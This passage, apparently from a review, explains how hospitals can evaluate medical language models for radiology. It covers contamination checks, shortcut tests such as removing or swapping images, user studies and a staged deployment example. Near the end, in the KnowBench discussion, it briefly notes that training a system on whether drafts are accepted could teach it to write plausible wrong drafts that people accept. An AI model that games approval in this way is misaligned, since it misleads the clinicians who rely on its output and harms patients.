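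Luo and colleagues also checked which ranking agreed better with outside tests, such as doctors' preferences and safety assessments. On the six comparisons with a reasonably clear relation, the item response ranking did better than plain accuracy on four and equally well on two. The gains were small, with the largest raising Kendall's tau from 0.508 to 0.552, or about two more pairs of models in the right order out of every hundred. Neither ranking predicted how well models summarise clinical notes, which is a different skill from answering exam questions, and the correlation was slightly negative for both.

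A related method estimates which fields each model has mastered. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine*, gave 41 models 2,809 unpublished questions from a Chinese test bank for medical students. Experts had labelled each question with the fields it requires, out of 22. For every possible combination of mastered fields, the method predicts which questions a model should get right. It then picks the combination whose predicted results are closest to the model's actual answers.

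The results show why such profiles shouldn't be taken literally. The method rated 36 of the 41 models as having mastered radiology based on three questions, which is too little evidence for a hospital choosing a model for its radiology department. It rated none as having mastered liver disorders, or a field that combines ECGs, blood pressure and blood fats, although the best models got about 91% of all the questions right. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model with one of the lowest total scores, was rated as having mastered at least 17 of the 22 fields.

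### Leaked questions

If a model saw the test questions in training, a good score may reflect memory. The usual check is to compare its score on public questions with its score on about equally hard questions that it cannot have seen. A large drop on the unseen questions is a warning sign, as is any improvement that comes from information a doctor would not need. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that merely naming the dataset in the prompt raised models' accuracy significantly, which suggests that the models had learned something about the dataset itself.

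The simplest source of unseen questions is a private set, such as the cases that the RSNA and the NOHARM team hold back. But a set stops being private once someone runs it through a service that stores what users send.

#### Rewording old questions

The second approach is to ask a new question about the same case. In *Performance Comparison of Cutting-Edge Large Language Models on the ACR In-Training Examination*, Young, Paloka and colleagues tested seven models, from GPT-4 to o3, on 106 public questions from the American College of Radiology's examination for doctors in training. They then rewrote 63 of the image questions to ask something new about the same image. Accuracy was 49.2% on the new versions and 56.1% on the matching originals. The difference was not statistically significant, and they conclude that contamination may have played only a limited role.

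The study is too small to support a stronger conclusion. If the 49.2% comes from one answer to each of 63 questions, its 95% interval runs from about 37% to 61%, so the true drop could be zero or more than 15 points. The study also reused the images, so a model that had seen an image with its diagnosis in training could use that memory to answer the new question too. A drop would not have proved a leak, since a rewritten question may be harder. Researchers can check for this by giving both versions to people who have seen neither.

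#### Writing a new test each time

The most thorough approach is to replace the questions regularly. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe MedEvalArena, which has the models write the test themselves. It works in three stages:

1. Six models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot and DeepSeek, write difficult multiple-choice questions with five options. The mix of specialties follows that of doctors in the US.
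2. The same six models judge every question. It stays in the test only if at least four call it logically sound and at least four rate its medical accuracy 3 or more out of 5. Each model keeps writing until 50 of its questions have passed.
3. All six models answer all 300 questions.

The researchers compared the 300 questions with several public sets, including MedQA and MedMCQA, and found no exact or near-exact copies. Their program looked for shared runs of ten tokens (words or parts of words), so it would miss a well-known case retold in new words, which a model can easily produce when it writes questions from memory.

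The models differed more as authors than as candidates.

| Developer of the model | Share of its questions that passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% |
| Google | 92.3% |
| Anthropic | 83.3% |
| Moonshot | 63.8% |
| xAI | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek | 46.0% |

When the six models answered the questions themselves, they scored between 85.7% and 91.7%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 9.2 points, so it could easily have missed a real gap of five points. Five physicians also answered a sample of 90 questions and got 85.6% right, against 94.4% for the models. That difference was not significant either, and the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 14 or 15 points. The 94.4% also overstates how well a single model would do, because it counts a question as right if at least three of the six models answered it correctly.

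The judging is the weak point of the design. The models that judge the questions also wrote them, so an error that most of the models share would pass as a correct answer, and models would score well by repeating it. Prem and colleagues tested whether judges favoured questions from their own model family. The estimates ranged from no favouritism to 11 percentage points, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. An 11-point bias would matter if it were real, so the result doesn't settle whether judges favour their own family.

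Writing a new test each year also makes scores hard to compare across years. If a model scores 88% in 2026 and its successor scores 91% on new questions in 2027, the questions may have become easier. Examination boards solve this by repeating a few secret questions from year to year and using item response methods to put both years' exams on one scale. The study tested the leading models of November 2025, a year before it appeared, so its ranking is already out of date. The method can easily produce a new ranking because writing and judging the questions takes no doctors' time, but doctors should still review a sample.

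### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that lets a model answer correctly without the ability being tested. Models can use shortcuts on questions they have never seen, so keeping the questions private doesn't prevent this. In all the checks for shortcuts, researchers change something about the question and see how the model's answer is affected.

#### Removing the image

If a model can answer a question about an X-ray without seeing the X-ray, the question does not test whether the model can read X-rays. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks were the easiest to answer.

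ReXVQA is a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Researchers trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on its public questions with all the images removed. On the hidden test questions, the model beat every leading model that was given the X-rays, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. ReXVQA scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model or radiologist reads X-rays, and a developer could reach the top of the ranking without meaning to cheat.

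The wording of the test also matters. Researchers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse with that instruction than when it got the same question with no image and no comment. In the second case, models tend to describe an image that does not exist, and they did so confidently more than 60% of the time on a set of 200 such questions. A department that uses the "please guess" version will therefore underestimate the problem. It should also find out what its software does when an X-ray fails to upload, since a made-up description could end up in a patient's report.

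Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning benchmarks with a method called B-Clean, which drops every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It left 514 of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions with images.

| Model | All questions, with images | All questions, without images | Remaining questions, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
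| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |

The middle column shows how much the models differ. Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy without the images and gained the most from seeing them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept three quarters. A hospital looking for a model that reads images would learn more from the difference between a model's accuracy with and without the images than from its total score.

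The cleaned scores need more caution, because the cleaning removes many good questions by chance. Each question has five options, so three models guessing independently would give at least one right answer on 49% of the questions. The cleaning also tends to leave questions on which a model's first guess is wrong. On a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned questions with the images in view, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The drop from 61.5% therefore cannot reflect only an inability to read the images. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are good only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

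The size of the problem varies widely from one benchmark to another. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models in ten domains. At least one model answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image, though with five attempts per question, many of those answers could have been lucky guesses. The image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points, depending on the domain.

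#### Swapping the image

A model may refuse to answer without an image and still make little use of the image when it has one. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes 2,548 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given finding is present, and swaps each X-ray for another patient's while keeping the question the same. A model that reads X-rays should keep its answer if the correct answer is the same for the new X-ray, and change it if the correct answer is the opposite. The last two columns cover only questions about whether a finding is present that the model got right before the swap.

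| Model | Accuracy | Kept its answer when the correct answer stayed the same | Changed its answer when the correct answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B, question text only | 55.3% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% |

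The ideal in both columns is 100%. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral changed its answer about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed, so its changes were unrelated to the finding. The first three models did use the X-ray, but when the correct answer reversed, they still gave about half of the answers that had originally been correct.

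The text-only model beat two models that could see the X-rays, but its 55.3% was only slightly more than the 52.0% it would have scored by answering "no" every time. Its advantage comes mainly from a group of 452 questions in which every finding is present. It scored 91.8% on these by nearly always answering "yes", and always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the models scored 50.0% to 73.0%.

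This audit covered only models whose weights anyone can download, and none of the strongest commercial models. With little work, a department with a few hundred labelled X-rays can run the test on any product that accepts a question and an image.

#### Clues in the clinical text

Radiologists get the request form as well as the scan, so a model can reasonably use both, but this makes it hard to tell how much the scan contributed. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at the university hospital in Aachen on 180 images, divided equally between X-rays, CT and MRI. Each model saw every image twice, once by itself and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint.

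The extra line of text raised the share of correct diagnoses from 10.6% to 24.0%. LLaVA-Med's correct diagnoses rose from 4 to 34 out of 180, so most of its later success probably came from the text. The models often justified their diagnoses with the symptoms or the patient's age without mentioning anything specific in the image. Two radiologists judged 70.2% of the described findings to be plausible for the diagnosis given, whether or not they were in the image, but 74.4% of all responses contained an invented finding or named the wrong body part or type of scan.

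The study did not run the models on the text without the images, so it does not show how many of the 24.0% needed the image. RadM-Bench did test models on text alone, and o3 earned most of its score on routine cases from the history alone. The Aachen team ran the models between December 2024 and March 2025, so the low scores are weak evidence about models on sale now. The design still works, and a department can complete it by running each case with the text alone, the image alone and both. If the software scores nearly as well with the text alone as with both, it is mostly guessing from the request form.

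#### Reordering the options and changing details

The order of the options changed some models' scores in Medmarks. The simplest check for multiple-choice questions is therefore to repeat each one with the correct answer in every position and give credit only if the model is right every time. With four options, a model that guesses at random will get credit for about one question in 256.

Moving the options doesn't remove every cue. The overlong correct options in the MRI test would stand out in any position. The department can check for such cues by scoring a simple rule, such as always choosing the longest option. If the rule does much better than guessing, the options need rewriting.

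The last check, like NOHARM's case variants, changes details that should not affect the answer, such as the name of the referring doctor or the order of the sentences. The total score can stay the same while individual answers change, as in the repeated neuroradiology runs, so the department should count how many answers switch between right and wrong. Some may switch because of the model's randomness, so the department should also run the unchanged questions twice and subtract the number of answers that switch between those runs.

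Programs can now make such changes automatically. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes one that uses AI agents to attack models' answers to MedQA and HealthBench. But *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, warns that the tests can become clinically unrealistic. Someone with clinical knowledge has to decide which details are irrelevant. The software should still flag the nodule of the man with the cough if his request form names a different doctor, but a change in its answer might be correct if the form says that he had smoked for forty years.

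## From benchmark scores to a decision about clinical use

Once a department has chosen good cases, checked the answers, and ruled out leaks and shortcuts, it knows how well the software does on a test. It still has to decide whether radiologists should use the software on patients, and researchers disagree about how much the score should count in that decision.

### The argument against deploying on a score

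Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmarks should only identify candidate models, never justify putting one into use. (They are not the team behind ReXrank.) They wrote the paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, which took place in July 2026. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Benchmarks help developers to improve their methods and to filter out weak models.
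2. Many models that topped benchmarks then did badly at clinical tasks that seemed closely related.
3. Other models with modest scores brought real clinical benefit.
4. A high score is therefore neither enough for benefit nor necessary for it, and hospitals need other evidence, such as prospective studies, which follow patients or users forward from the start.
5. Developers have too little reason to collect such evidence, so policy should change their incentives.

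On the conference's website, the abstract of *Position* says that benchmarks "often tell us very little about deployment readiness". The revised abstract says that they "fundamentally cannot establish" it. The revised claim is easier to defend, because a score can make success much more likely without establishing that a model is ready for deployment.

Sepsis software is a well-known case of a tool that disappointed hospitals. Stanford's *Flying in the Dark* describes a widely used program for spotting sepsis early. When researchers at the University of Michigan applied it to data from 30,000 patients at the university's hospital, it missed about two thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model scored much better, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in a study at several centres, but according to *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior*, only 13% to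 26% of its alarms were correct. Anyone who knew the program's sensitivity and specificity, and how rare sepsis was, could have calculated that percentage without a trial.

Evidence on medical AI more broadly supports the same conclusion. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI lacks punch in clinical settings* reports on a 2021 study of 65 trials of medical AI. In 40% of the trials, the tool brought no clinical benefit, although most of the tools had done well in development and validation. The other 60% showed some benefit, so good validation results still had some value. The true share with a benefit may be lower, since trials with negative results are less likely to be published, as Insight's *Theory to Therapy* points out. The 2021 study also predates today's language models, so it supports the argument only by analogy.

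A model with a modest score could still help by detecting things that its user misses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 X-rays each show one nodule and a radiologist finds 80 of them. The model could help by finding some of the other 20.

| | Finds alone | Of the radiologist's 80 | Of the 20 the radiologist missed | Radiologist and program together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 85 | 78 | 7 | 87 |
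| Program 2 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 95 |

Program 1 would score far higher on a benchmark, but Program 2 adds twice as much. The last column is optimistic because it assumes that the radiologist accepts every correct suggestion and is never misled by a wrong one. If a program raised many false alarms, the radiologist would lose patience with it long before it found the fifteenth nodule.

### Trials take longer than models last

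The best reply to Zhang, Jeong and colleagues is that their standard is hard to meet. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) cites a count of 4,609 peer-reviewed papers on language models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) notes that many systems in the literature no longer reflect what is in use. According to Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical tools. No hospital could run trials of even a small fraction of them, so some screening is unavoidable.

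The reply shows that hospitals need scores to narrow down the models, which Zhang, Jeong and colleagues accept, but not that a score is enough for the final choice. If a trial takes two years and a model is out of date after six months, the sensible response is a faster study, such as a silent test or a short randomised pilot. A hospital can also ask the supplier for a locked version of the model, which McKinney and colleagues recommend for evaluations, so that it uses the same version on the ward that it tested.

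Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, argue that a hospital worried about cost can begin by listing the assumptions behind a benchmark. These might include, for example, that a doctor writes the question, that the question is complete, or that the model's answer is the final decision. A small sample of real conversations is enough to check some assumptions, but those about what people do with the answer require experiments with users. Raman and colleagues propose that developers publish a "BenchmarkCard" listing the assumptions, though nobody has yet shown that the cards lead to better decisions.

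Weak incentives probably explain more of the shortage of real-world testing than cost does. *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024) attributes the shortage to inadequate regulatory and business incentives. A company that can already sell a model on its benchmark scores risks losing sales if it runs a trial and the model does poorly.

### What happens when people use the model

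*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) is the clearest test of this. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each had a different model to consult (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

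When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used the models.

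In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something important. Across all conversations, the models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, but they suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34% of these were correct. Users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

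Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted this. They picked 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions, and in several scenarios a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. They then replaced the human users with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people did, and their results in a scenario did not predict how real people would do in it. This casts doubt on the many benchmarks that use simulated patients.

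Raman and colleagues used the study's data to split the fall from 95% to 34% into steps.

| Who describes the case, and who gives the answer | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Doctors describe it in full, and the model answers | 95% |
| Members of the public describe it in one message, and the model answers | 83% |
| Members of the public describe it in a conversation, and the model answers | 64% |
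| Members of the public have the conversation and then answer themselves | 34% |

A better benchmark, with several turns and messages from real patients, could have revealed the first 31 points of the fall. The last 30 points appear only when a person has to decide what to do with the model's answer, so a hospital that wants a chatbot for patients has to test it with patients. The split between the two parts is approximate and comes from one study.

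The participants in Bean and colleagues' study were acting out a scenario and were not ill. The models they used date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores would carry over to real users or only widen the gap between scores and results with users. Somebody would have to repeat the experiment with current models to find out.

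#### Clinicians with and without a model

Doctors know more than the public, but access to a model does not automatically improve their performance either. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 working paper by Agarwal and colleagues, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. In a study by Brodeur and colleagues, doctors with a language model did only marginally better on diagnostic problems than doctors without one, and the model alone did best.

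These studies tested too narrow a part of the job to show that the model should work alone, as some people conclude. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most comparisons of doctors and models use simulated cases and tidy written narratives, and that good results on them do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. A more cautious conclusion is that how a doctor receives the model's advice matters about as much as its accuracy.

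In *Does LLM assistance improve healthcare delivery?* (2026), Abaluck and colleagues studied real care in which a model advised health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. According to Raman and colleagues, the workers reconsidered their diagnoses and test orders, and rated the notes written with the model more favourably. A survey of the workers would have suggested that the tool was a success, but they got no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

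### A trial with patients: mammography in Sweden

Radiology has better outcome evidence than most fields. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. The trial tested an AI system built to read mammograms, not a language model, so the results do not carry over to GPT or Claude, but it is still a good example of what to measure.

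In the trial, radiologists using the AI system found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A rough calculation combines the two results. Suppose the women screened without AI had 1,000 cancers, 738 found at screening and 262 found between screenings (interval cancers). If the AI group was the same size and had 12% fewer interval cancers, it had about 231. These make up 19.5% of that group's cancers, so it had about 1,180 in all, of which about 950 were found at screening. The AI group therefore had roughly 210 more cancers found at screening and 30 fewer interval cancers, a ratio of about seven to one.

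Some of the other extra cancers may be ones that a later screening would have found, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused any trouble, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. A higher detection rate, which is what a benchmark measures, cannot distinguish between the two, but results from later rounds of screening could help.

The same difficulty arises in colonoscopy. Health IT Answers' *More Evidence That We Need More Evidence for AI Interventions* describes software that points out polyps during the examination. In a review of earlier trials, doctors who used it detected more adenomas, which can turn into cancer, but no more of the advanced ones, and they removed more harmless polyps. In a newer randomised trial, doctors found advanced growths in 34.8% of patients when they used the software and in 34.6% when they didn't.

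The Swedish trial's interim report also showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer. A screening programme short of radiologists might adopt the system for that reason alone, provided that it misses no more cancers than before. GE HealthCare's *I reviewed 160 healthcare AI papers* mentions a larger study, PRAIM, which enrolled 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites, though GE sells imaging equipment and has an interest in the conclusion.

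### From a shortlist to daily use

A department cannot run a trial of 106,000 patients on every product, but it can test them in stages, with each stage more expensive than the last and limited to fewer products. *RESPClinBench* (2026), a test for lung medicine, recommends a similar approach that starts with silent or simulated use.

Suppose a department wants software to draft the impression of its CT reports. Three products remain after a first look. A is the newest general-purpose model, B is a cheaper general-purpose model, and C is tuned on radiology reports. The numbers in this example are invented.

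| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test, out of 100 | 92 | 84 | 71 |
| Radiology test, acceptable drafts out of 200 | 166 | 158 | 172 |
| Silent test on local reports, serious errors in 400 drafts | 14 | 5 | 9 |

#### State the use

The department writes down that the software will draft impressions for adult chest and abdominal CT reports from a radiologist's dictated findings, and that the radiologist will edit and sign every report. Before seeing any results, it also requires that at most 3% of drafts contain a serious error, meaning one that could change a patient's treatment, and that the drafts save at least ten seconds per report. If it set these limits later, it might be tempted to relax them for a favourite product that fell short.

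#### Shortlist by general score

General scores are free and cover nearly every general-purpose model, so they are a sensible way to shorten a long list. In the example, the department had already ruled out six other products because they scored below 65 or could not meet the hospital's privacy rules. It should not rank the remaining products by this score, because a general test separates strong models poorly. If the company has not published a score for C, the department should accept the score of the general model C is built on.

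#### Screen with a specialty test

The three products then draft impressions for 200 published CT reports from other hospitals. Two radiologists and an oncologist judge the drafts without knowing which product wrote them. The panel includes an oncologist because the doctors who receive impressions have preferred different ones from the radiologists who write them. C scores highest and B lowest, but all three pass the 70% minimum, and the gaps between them are too small to eliminate any product.

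#### Test silently on local cases

The software now runs for a few weeks on 400 consecutive CT reports from the department. The radiologists write their own impressions as usual and never see the drafts, so errors in the drafts cannot harm patients. Afterwards, two radiologists check the drafts and the original impressions for serious errors without knowing who or what wrote each one. They find five in the drafts and eight in the originals. Without the count from the originals, the department would not know whether five errors is good or bad.

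Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from modelling data from several institutions. A hospital cannot reliably predict whether a model will bring benefit or harm from the model's identity or the published literature. In the example, the local results reverse much of the earlier order. Model B made the fewest errors, although it led on neither test. Model A wrote long impressions and kept recommending follow-up scans that the hospital's policy does not call for. Model C, which had been trained on other hospitals' reports, sometimes left out the comparison with an earlier scan.

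A's 14 errors are 3.5% of its drafts, just over the limit, which could be bad luck. The comparison with B on the same reports is stronger evidence against A. A alone was wrong on 12 reports and B alone on 3, and a split that uneven would happen about 4% of the time if they were equally good. Between B and C the split was 3 to 7, and one that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. The department cannot say which of those two is safer, so it takes B forward because it costs less and keeps C in reserve. It could not have predicted this result beforehand, and with other numbers A might have won at every stage.

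#### Run a supervised pilot

The radiologists now see the drafts. Twelve of them work for eight weeks, four with drafts and four without, in an order drawn at random for each person. A second reader checks 600 signed reports from the weeks with drafts and 600 from the weeks without.

| | Without drafts | With B's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to write and sign the impression | 70 seconds | 52 seconds |
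| Serious errors in 600 signed reports | 12 | 11 |

B saves 18 seconds per report, which is more than the department asked for. The error rates look equal, but with 600 reports in each group, the true change could be from 1.7 percentage points better to 1.4 worse. A department that needs more certainty would need a longer pilot.

It could also measure how much of each draft the radiologists change. *KnowBench* (2026) proposes this as a general measure for clinical AI, and reports that its makers' own documentation system saves 97.99% of the effort, over more than a million signed encounters. But a radiologist who signs without reading also leaves the draft unchanged, so the figure can rise because the drafts got better or because people stopped checking. KnowBench's makers also train their system on the same signal, which could teach it to write drafts that people accept, including plausible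 wrong ones. Edits are useful for finding the kinds of report that the system drafts badly, but they should not replace checking the signed reports.

#### Monitor, and test again after every update

After the pilot, the second reader checks 200 randomly chosen signed reports a month. If 2% still contain a serious error, the reader should find about four a month. Nine or more would turn up by chance in about 2% of months, so the department can treat nine or more as the signal to stop and investigate. If the error rate doubled to 4%, this rule would catch the increase after about two and a half months on average, and a larger monthly sample would catch it sooner.

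*RESPClinBench* advises hospitals to evaluate the exact model version and settings they use, log inputs and outputs, and repeat the validation after each update. Repeating it takes fairly little work with the 400 reports from the silent test, because the department can run a new version on them overnight and the radiologists only have to read the drafts that changed in substance. The set needs recent reports from time to time, or it will gradually stop resembling the department's work. Hospitals can also learn from users' reactions. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, worked on predicting which requests to a language model in a hospital's record system would lead users to reject the answer.

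The radiologists' checking needs testing too. Every few months, the department can give them 40 old reports with an error planted in each draft, outside normal work so that no patient is affected, and count how many they correct. Suppose they miss one in four. B's drafts contain a serious error 1.25% of the time, so about 0.3% of signed reports would contain one. Suppose a better model then halves the errors in the drafts, but the radiologists come to trust it and miss two in three. The share of signed reports with a serious error would rise to about 0.4%.
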